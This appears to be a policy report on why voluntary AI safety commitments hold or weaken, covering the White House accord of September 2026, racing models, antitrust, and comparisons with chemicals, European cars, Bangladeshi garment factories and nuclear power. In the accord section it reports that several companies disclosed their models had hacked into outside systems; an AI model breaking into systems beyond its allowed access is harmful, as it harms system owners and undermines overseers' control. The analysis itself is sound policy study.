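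Reviewers complained that the companies' frameworks rarely state thresholds as numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. Such a trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, which is close to what many of the thresholds describe. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing of a model related to its internal use, and it acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

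The index has the same main weakness as the 2025 study, because the institute relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies report. The index's reviewers could also weigh the indicators in each category as they saw fit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to build their own safety controls.

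A more sceptical panel might well have given higher grades. The retreat from pausing would have been harder to dispute, at least for Anthropic, whose own policy documents show it.

### Broken, revised, or too vague to break

People often describe all of these cases as broken promises, but that runs together three different problems.

A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what the promise still requires. The clearest cases are Mistral and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments but, the institute found, had not published safety frameworks by June 2026. Outsiders can easily notice a missing document, but such clear cases are rare, partly because most promises concern conduct that outsiders can't see, such as how carefully a company runs its safety tests.

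A revised promise is one that the company changes before breaking it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits this description by the company's own account, which says that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals continued, had not yet arisen. Critics think this is too lenient. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that the old policy had been presented as unconditional. The commenter recalled that Anthropic's employees had spoken of revising it as they learned more, but not of making it depend on competitors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company went back on its word.

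*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, because companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and will keep bad policies if every change is treated as a betrayal. This is a good argument for letting companies change the interval between tests. It is weaker for a promise to stop, because a company makes that promise in advance to bind itself when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic may be right that its old promise would have made the world less safe, but anyone who had counted on the promise lost it before it could serve that purpose.

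Some promises are too vague to break. In 2023 the companies committed to "protecting children", without saying from what or how well. More recently, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for the option of pausing frontier development. The institute notes that the pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped simultaneously on the same verifiable terms. None of the proposals defines what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so any of these companies can continue development without slowing down and still not contradict itself.

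Each problem needs a different remedy. Outside checks can catch a broken promise, but they can't stop a company from openly changing its policy. Preventing that would require a notice period or a rule that someone else must approve the change. For vague promises, Wang and colleagues recommend that every commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

### The White House accord of September 2026

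Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. By then, several of them had disclosed that their models had hacked into outside systems. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026), Robles reports that on the day of the signing the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

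The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
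2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord sets no penalties. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

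The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some after meeting the companies, and Stan lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

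These commitments improve on those of 2023, which had no deadlines and no outside auditor. In January, a journalist will be able to find out whether Meta, for example, has hired an auditor. But the deadlines are mostly for setting up the controls. Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor has examined a single model. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, and under the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board, but the company doesn't have to publish them.

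The wording on the board committee is even looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by the end of January, so a company could miss that date and still say it kept its commitment.

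## Why a voluntary promise holds or breaks

Competition is the usual explanation for weakened safety promises. Anthropic gave it when it dropped its commitment to pause, and it can apply even to a company whose managers sincerely want to be careful. The argument has four premises:

1. Care is costly. Tests and safeguards take money, computing power and, above all, time.
2. When one developer slows down, its rivals gain customers, investment or a technical lead.
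3. Outsiders can't easily see whether a developer has kept its promise.
4. A developer caught breaking its promise pays little for it.

If all four are true, a developer loses by keeping its promise, even if it would prefer that everyone kept theirs. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

### A race between two developers

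Suppose developers A and B have both promised to finish their safety tests before releasing a model. Each decides whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, are invented numbers that represent everything a developer cares about, including profit and its own losses from an accident.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
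| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A is careless** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 from being careful and 8 from being careless. If B is careless, A gets 2 from being careful and 3 from being careless. A therefore does better by being careless whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been careful. The promise doesn't change this, because it doesn't alter any of the payoffs.

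A penalty changes the payoffs. A developer gains 2 by being careless if its rival is careful, and 1 if its rival is careless too, so a penalty above 2 that is sure to be imposed makes care the better choice in both cases. With a penalty of 1.5, a developer would still gain by being careless against a careful rival, so one of the two would probably cheat. If only one breach in four is detected, the penalty has to exceed 8, which is all that a developer earns when it alone is careless.

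*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster improves a lab's chance of winning commercial leadership. A catastrophe would wipe out all three, but each lab weighs only its own share of that loss. In the main scenario, racing labs spend half their computing power on this research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

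If only one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow down a little too, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan presents this as a weak result for unilateral restraint, though it is not far below the 33% one might expect from one lab out of three. But the lab that chooses to slow down is the only one that gives up its place in the race.

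These figures rest on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be for labs to race this hard, not whether they do. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main scenario.

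The model is also relevant to the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed. In the model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

### How the threat of a law supports a promise

A law that has not passed can act as a penalty, if companies expect legislators to pass it when they behave badly. Economists worked this out for pollution. In the model of Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, a regulator offers a polluter a voluntary agreement, and legislation may follow if they don't reach one. In its simplest form, the company accepts a voluntary cost V only if

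V ≤ p × C

where p is the chance of legislation without an agreement and C is what the legislation would cost the company.

If a testing law would cost a developer $400 million and has a 25% chance of passing, the developer would accept up to $100 million of voluntary effort that was certain to prevent it. A promise that only halved the chance of a law would be worth $50 million. Segerson and Miceli find that, with a single company, there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. How much the company does under it depends on how likely the law is to pass. If that chance is high enough, the agreement may achieve the best level of protection for society.

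But signing can weaken the threat of legislation. Legislators who have announced a deal turn to other business, and campaigners find it harder to argue that a law is urgent. If the chance of legislation falls to 10% after the developer signs, breaking the promise has an expected cost of only $40 million. The developer then has no financial reason to spend more than that on keeping the promise, even if it promised $100 million. A government that wants the full amount spent has to keep the threat credible, for example by leaving a finished bill before the legislature until the developer has done the work.

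Delay weakens the threat further. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, assumes that a regulator can punish a broken promise only by going to the legislature afterwards. The company therefore keeps its promise only if doing so costs no more than the discounted future cost of the law and the lobbying against it. An impatient company may sign just to postpone the law, with no intention of complying. Frontier developers have unusually strong reasons to be impatient, since a year's delay may cover several generations of models.

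Somebody also has to make the threat. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) point out that political campaigns take time and money, so an industry can prevent one by giving citizens just enough of what they want that campaigning for the rest isn't worth it. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups and found that a greater threat led companies to release smaller amounts of toxic chemical waste. The measure is indirect, because places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

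A law that is moderately likely to pass can produce less voluntary effort than one that is unlikely to pass. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that must offer M − k/p units of effort to prevent a campaign for a law, where M is the effort the law would require, k is the cost of campaigning, and p is the chance that the proposed law passes. Suppose M is 100, k is 5, and the industry's costs rise with the square of its effort. At a 6% chance, about 17 units prevent the campaign, and the industry supplies them. At 50%, it would need to supply 90, so it does better to do nothing and hope that the law fails. At 95%, the law is almost certain to pass, so the industry supplies about 95 units to avoid it.

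A federal safety law is still unlikely in December 2026, so the simple rule predicts modest promises, and the White House accord fits that prediction. The first safety frameworks fit it less well because they appeared well before any law required them. Lyon and Maxwell discuss a similar puzzle, in which American companies cut greenhouse gases while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. One of their explanations is that companies unsure of their opponents' strength may do more than necessary as a precaution. Developers may also have reasons for caution that have little to do with legislation.

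When several companies are involved, each would also like the others to do the work of averting a law. Segerson and Miceli find that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that some companies still have reason to join when the government threatens the whole industry with a tax. Having only some companies join may be enough for pollution, where the harm depends on the total, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI if a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

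### When the same companies meet again

The two-developer game is played once, but real developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. Suppose A and B repeat the game, and each stays careful until the other is careless, then is careless in every later round. Cheating gains 2 in the current round and loses 3 in every later one. If a developer values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the promise holds when 3*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2. This means *d* must be at least 0.4, which doesn't require a company to be very patient. If the rival takes two rounds to notice the breach, *d* must be at least 0.63.

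Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a richer version. Two companies choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading model is ahead of safety. A disaster ends both companies' profits. In the simplest case, where the risk λ is constant once a model is ahead, the outcome depends on two cut-offs:

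- below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a joint slowdown;
- between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and slowing down are stable, and each company does what it expects of the other;
- above (1 − g)α, slowing down is stable and an all-out race is not.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the companies then give up less growth by waiting for safety.

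This is a serious reply to the claim that restraint always loses. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies care only about the disaster's effect on their own profits, so they may keep racing despite a risk that the public would find intolerable. Secrecy can also undermine a slowdown. Developers often have stronger models in-house than they have released, and the longer a model stays hidden, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival reacts. A slowdown survives any delay in that reaction if the risk is high enough, but at moderate risk it survives only if the delay is short.

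A laboratory version of the race gives some support to both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants took account of how their opponent had just behaved, which makes mutual restraint possible. But those who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. An AI company's board might act differently from people playing a simplified game, but a developer that has fallen behind seems the most likely to break its promise.

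Repeated dealings also help enforce a promise only if companies can punish whoever breaks it in a later round, and they can't if the first company to build some very powerful system wins for good. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, observes that existing models are largely based on such a winner-takes-all race, and argues that joint testing and shared safety benchmarks could make the real race more cooperative. So far the lead has kept changing hands. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, describing at least five frontier labs overtaking each other on some benchmark every week. That could change if AI comes to do most of the research that improves AI.

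### Reputation, staff and customers

A company may keep a promise because breaking it would hurt its reputation. In Cavaliere's model (*Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, 1999), a company that sells repeatedly to the same public can have reason to build a reputation for environmental quality, depending on what consumers know. This incentive works poorly for AI promises that customers can't check, such as those about guarding model weights.

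Employees can see more than outsiders, but Google's staff could not stop the company from abandoning a pledge they had obtained. Google made the pledge, on weapons and surveillance, in 2018 after staff protested against Project Maven, a military AI contract. Wildeford recounts that Google took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, in 2021 and later dismissed employees who protested against it.

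Senior employees of several labs have doubted that a company can slow down alone. In a July 2026 statement, they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support an international effort, according to a lawsuit that Vanderpool (2026) summarises.

Customer demand is the best reason to think that investing in safety can benefit a company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that safer systems tend to be worth more and to cause fewer accidents for which the company is liable. A company guaranteed to be first would therefore invest in safety out of self-interest. They add that competition can still push investment below that level, so customer demand reduces underinvestment in safety but doesn't eliminate it.

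Demand for safety may also reach the wrong companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its safety work. Customers also pay mainly for safety they can notice, such as a chatbot that doesn't insult their own customers, and have much less reason to pay for protecting strangers from a biological weapon.

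### Punishing only those who sign

Some voluntary schemes have penalties. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model teams racing for a large prize. Careful teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Careless teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed *s*, but a disaster may destroy their winnings. When *s* is 1.5, the results depend on the chance of disaster:

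- below 33% (1 − 1/*s*), the teams do better as a group by taking the risk;
- between 33% and 78%, they would do better as a group by being careful, but competition makes them careless;
- above 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)), the danger is enough to make them careful.

Punishing every careless team would help when the risk is in the middle range, but it could suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. A regulator who knew the risk could avoid that mistake, but nobody knows it well when a technology is new. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to commit to safety, and punish only those that commit and then cheat. When the risk is low, most teams stay out and innovate. In the middle range, commitment spreads because committed teams take precautions only when their rival has also committed, so a team that refuses can't take advantage of a careful rival.

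This model is probably the best theoretical case for voluntary commitments, but it supports only promises backed by sanctions. Teams choose whether to join, but if one joins and cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down. Where punishment is inefficient, some cheating persists. The White House accord has no such sanction. California's SB 53 does, but it is mandatory for large developers.

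In the model, a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable because a disaster only wipes out the careless team's winnings and hurts nobody outside the race. If the model also included bystanders' losses, the range in which it is best to leave companies alone would shrink, perhaps to very little.

### Why rivals may not be free to agree

Developers could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that fix prices or limit output. A pact to train or release models more slowly can look like a limit on output, since customers would wait longer for a better product. Such a pact may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme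 Court rejected the argument that price competition between engineers should be restricted because it would make their work dangerous.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI soon voiced support. Six days later, four consumers sued the four companies, alleging an illegal agreement that reduced the value of their AI subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one.

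The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because several executives can favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. But a slowdown becomes more effective as it becomes more like a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts longer when each company learns quickly what the other is developing. That could mean rivals exchanging details of unreleased products, which competition lawyers usually warn them against.

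Companies can more safely lobby together for regulation or develop shared safety standards. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs don't object to joint lobbying for regulation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which qualifying standard-setting and joint research get a "rule of reason" assessment, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. The accord's regular meetings on safety standards might qualify, and they would be easier to defend than an agreement on pace, although Gan notes that the meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

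A friendly administration can't remove the antitrust risk by itself. Baasch said in March 2026 that antitrust enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI, but consumers can sue on their own and recover three times their losses. Officials also can't protect an agreement just by approving of it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that government employees' tacit approval would not have given oil companies immunity for a scheme to raise prices.

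Congress could pass an exemption that lets developers negotiate their own slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one "a ruse". Even if the companies' motives are good, meetings about the pace of research would give rivals a chance to discuss prices or ways to keep out a newcomer, and the companies could still abandon the slowdown when it became expensive.

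A public rule avoids the need for an agreement. If a statute limited how fast every developer could scale up its models, each would obey it separately, without having to negotiate with rivals or trust their promises. A penalty larger than the gain from cheating would also change every developer's payoffs. But someone would have to choose the right limit and detect breaches. Gan notes that a lab that secretly went faster would still improve its odds of winning, so if regulators couldn't check compliance, each developer would have much the same reason to cheat as before.

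## Voluntary programmes and binding law in other industries

If the models of competition and penalties are right, a promise that outsiders can neither check nor enforce should weaken once it becomes expensive to keep. Several older industries have made such promises, usually after a disaster or under threat of a law, and their records are long enough to test the idea. The records of chemical companies and European carmakers mostly support it. American nuclear operators are the best-known exception. Clothing brands in Bangladesh allow a direct comparison, because two groups of them tackled the same problem at the same time, one under a contract with trade unions and the other without one.

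### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged the reputation of other chemical companies, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

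Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise, but not how much pollution they had to cut. A member had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but chose its own target, so it could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

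The first large test came in 2000, when King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members with non-members. The study covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government register to which American factories must report their emissions. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

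Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left after the first year, which made any effect of membership hard to detect this way. It is safer to conclude only that they found no sign that Responsible Care sped up its members' improvement.

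The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing the attention of campaigners and neighbours to companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what Responsible Care achieved.

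#### Did the programme cause the difference?

Comparing members with non-members makes the programme look less effective than it is if companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, and more effective than it is if they join because they were about to cut it anyway.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If emissions at plants like the one in Louisiana still differ from those at similar plants elsewhere, membership is a likely cause.

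A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of reductions.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution by a sixth. An earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no average reduction, and found increases of 7–9% only in some calculations. The method also assumes that what a company such as Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't help its plants in Louisiana.

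#### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but still worth $180 million a year in avoided losses.

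One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. A company has reason to follow good advice about preventing explosions even if nobody enforces it. If that is right, voluntary AI commitments should work best against failures that hurt the developer itself, such as theft of its model weights, and worst against harm to strangers.

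#### What outside certification added

After the critical findings, the association replaced the old codes with a new management system, and from 2005 it required members to obtain third-party certification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes how the research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". However, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) later followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents either in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

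Certification may have had an effect too small to detect. But auditors certify that a company has a management system, not that the system reduces pollution. The White House accord of September 2026 could have the same problem, because it also relies on outside auditors and lets each developer write its own minimum standards.

Responsible Care took very little power away from its member companies. They still decided how much to emit, and the association could not stop them. It relied on what members chose to report. Outsiders learned much more from the Toxics Release Inventory, which exists because Congress made reporting compulsory. Without that binding rule, economists could not have found out whether the voluntary programme worked.

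### European cars: a pledge, then a limit

In the mid-1990s the European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2010 at the latest, down from 186 in 1995. The European Parliament asked for legal limits, but the carmakers' association, ACEA, offered a voluntary commitment instead. In July 1998 it promised that its members' new cars would average 140 grams by 2008, 25% less than in 1995.

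The European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) reproduces the carmakers' pledge. In some ways the pledge was much better than most AI commitments, because it had a numerical target, a deadline, an agreed laboratory test and a joint review in 2003. The Commission also backed it with a threat in *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*, which said the Commission intended to propose a law if the carmakers missed the target or made too little progress, unless the reasons were beyond their control.

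The carmakers got a good deal in return. They assumed that the pledge would be a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption and CO2 for as long as they honoured it. They also made it conditional on foreign rivals making equivalent efforts, much as Anthropic's present promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors do. The Commission was able to seek those efforts in a way that no single company could, and by 2000 it had obtained similar commitments from the Japanese and Korean carmakers, with a deadline one year after the European one.

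The pledge had two weak points. The target was collective, so a company with a tenth of the sales that cut its own average by 10 grams would lower the group's figure by only 1 gram. Official reports were also not to include individual companies' results, supposedly to avoid distorting competition, so a company that relied on the others to make the cuts faced little risk of bad publicity. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* points out that the public, including investors, could not see how the costs would be divided among carmakers.

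ACEA's members averaged about 164 grams in 2003, slightly better than the indicative range of 165–170 that the Commission had promised to monitor. They cut only 3 more grams in the next three years. By 2008 they had reached about 153 grams, roughly seven-tenths of the promised reduction. The pledge cannot be credited with all of that reduction, because fuel prices, taxes and better diesel engines would have lowered emissions somewhat without it.

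#### The binding limits

In February 2007 the European Commission announced that it would propose a law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set a fleet average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre and gave each manufacturer its own target, which was higher for makers of heavier cars. The targets applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015. The Commission had to publish every manufacturer's target and result each year.

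A manufacturer that exceeded its target paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A company that sold a million cars and was 5 grams over would have owed €235 million. Since 2019 every excess gram has cost €95, so the same company would now owe €475 million.

New cars averaged 153.6 grams across the whole market in 2008 and 145.7 in 2009. A European Parliament summary calls this the largest relative drop since monitoring began, and it came three years before the first penalties. Carmakers may have been preparing for the limits, but a recession and subsidies for scrapping old cars were also pushing buyers towards smaller models. The European Environment Agency reports that almost all manufacturers were meeting their binding targets by 2024, and it gives a provisional average of 96.7 grams for 2025.

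The law was in some ways weaker than the promise. In 1998 the carmakers had agreed to consider moving towards 120 grams by 2012, whereas the law required 130 and did not apply in full until 2015. It also had generous exceptions. In 2012 a car emitting less than 50 grams counted as three and a half cars, which let a manufacturer offset many ordinary ones. Small manufacturers could apply for easier targets, and companies of any size could pool their fleets.

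#### The laboratory and the road

All of these figures come from laboratory tests, which became less realistic over time. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) reports that cars with combustion engines emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, but about 37% more in 2016. Official emissions could therefore have fallen by 24% between those years without any improvement on the road.

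The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and has required new cars to record their fuel consumption since 2021. Using records from about 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions from new cars fell by 15% between 2018 and 2023, while the official figure fell by 28%. Excluding zero-emission cars, real emissions fell by only 1%. The Associated Press's *Most cars in Europe still emit the same amount of CO2* (2024) reports a similar finding by the EU's auditors, who compared cars with those of 12 years earlier.

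The gap is largest for plug-in hybrids, which emitted about five times their official value in 2023, mainly because the test overstates how much people drive them on electricity. The EU corrected the formula in 2025 and plans to do so again in 2027. But newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

The limits had some success, since the remaining real reduction came from electric cars, which the limits gave manufacturers a strong reason to sell. The gap had also started growing while the pledge was in force, since the pledge used the same kind of laboratory test. Still, a penalty of €95 per gram makes it worth spending money to look good in the test. A law that required a certain score on an AI safety test would give developers the same reason to improve the score without improving the model.

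Under the pledge, the carmakers decided how to divide the work among themselves, and outsiders knew only the average. Under the law, elected politicians set the limit, and anyone could look up how far each company was from it. The law gave nobody the power to stop sales, because a manufacturer over its limit can pay a penalty and keep selling. Manufacturers still decided how to meet the limit, including how to prepare cars for the test.

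### Bangladesh: the Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered staff back in. Auditors had checked working conditions at factories in the building on behalf of Western buyers, but these checks did not cover its structural safety.

Two rival schemes followed within months. About 200 brands, many of them European, eventually joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with international and Bangladeshi trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American retailers set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had fewer than 30 members. The Accord covered around 1,600 factories and the Alliance around 700, and some factories were in both.

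Under both schemes, engineers inspected each factory for structural, electrical and fire hazards, and the factory then had to carry out a repair plan. Either scheme could cut off a factory that refused, and the factory would then lose orders from all of that scheme's members. The schemes differed mainly in who could enforce the brands' commitments.

Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the Accord's steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. A union that thought a brand was breaking its obligations could take the complaint to this committee and then to binding arbitration, and ask a court to enforce the award. In 2016, the unions brought two arbitration cases in The Hague against brands they accused of failing to make suppliers fix hazards in time or to help pay for the work. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

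The Alliance's members also had obligations, such as paying fees and dropping suspended factories. But company representatives shared its board with outside members, no union was a party to the agreement, and workers' representatives had no contract they could take to arbitration. If Walmart had stopped pressing a supplier to install fire doors, the other members could have objected, but the supplier's workers could not have enforced anything.

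By the time the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, both it and the binding Accord were reporting that their factories had corrected around nine-tenths of the hazards inspectors had found. Many factories in both schemes missed their original deadlines. The schemes produced these figures themselves, and the Alliance might have done less without the Accord as a standard of comparison. Still, the figures don't show that arbitration made factories safer than the Alliance's methods did, and they suggest that companies can carry out a voluntary programme when engineers can see the hazard, the repair list is finite, and the buyers control the suppliers' income.

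The Accord gave unions a share in its decisions and workers a right to refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. Factory owners lost control over their own repairs and got no seat on the steering committee. They and the Bangladeshi government resisted what they saw as foreign buyers running a national industry, and a court case nearly forced the scheme out of the country. In 2020 the Accord handed its work to a Bangladeshi council in which factory owners, brands and unions have equal representation. The owners' complaint about who held power over them was reasonable, though the Accord was right to restrain them.

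### Nuclear power: INPO

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but it led American nuclear operators to believe that another accident at any company's plant might close every plant in the country. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company running a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

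Every couple of years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the operators' chief executives, so one whose plant has done badly has to face the others. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its members graded themselves.

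Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. One reason, reflected in the title, was that each operator's future depended on the worst-run plant in the country. King and Lenox, who compare INPO with Responsible Care, report Rees's other reasons. INPO involved far fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also stood behind INPO. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC inspected both times and ordered a shutdown in one case. Operators also depend on a mutual insurer that requires them to belong to INPO and takes its grades into account.

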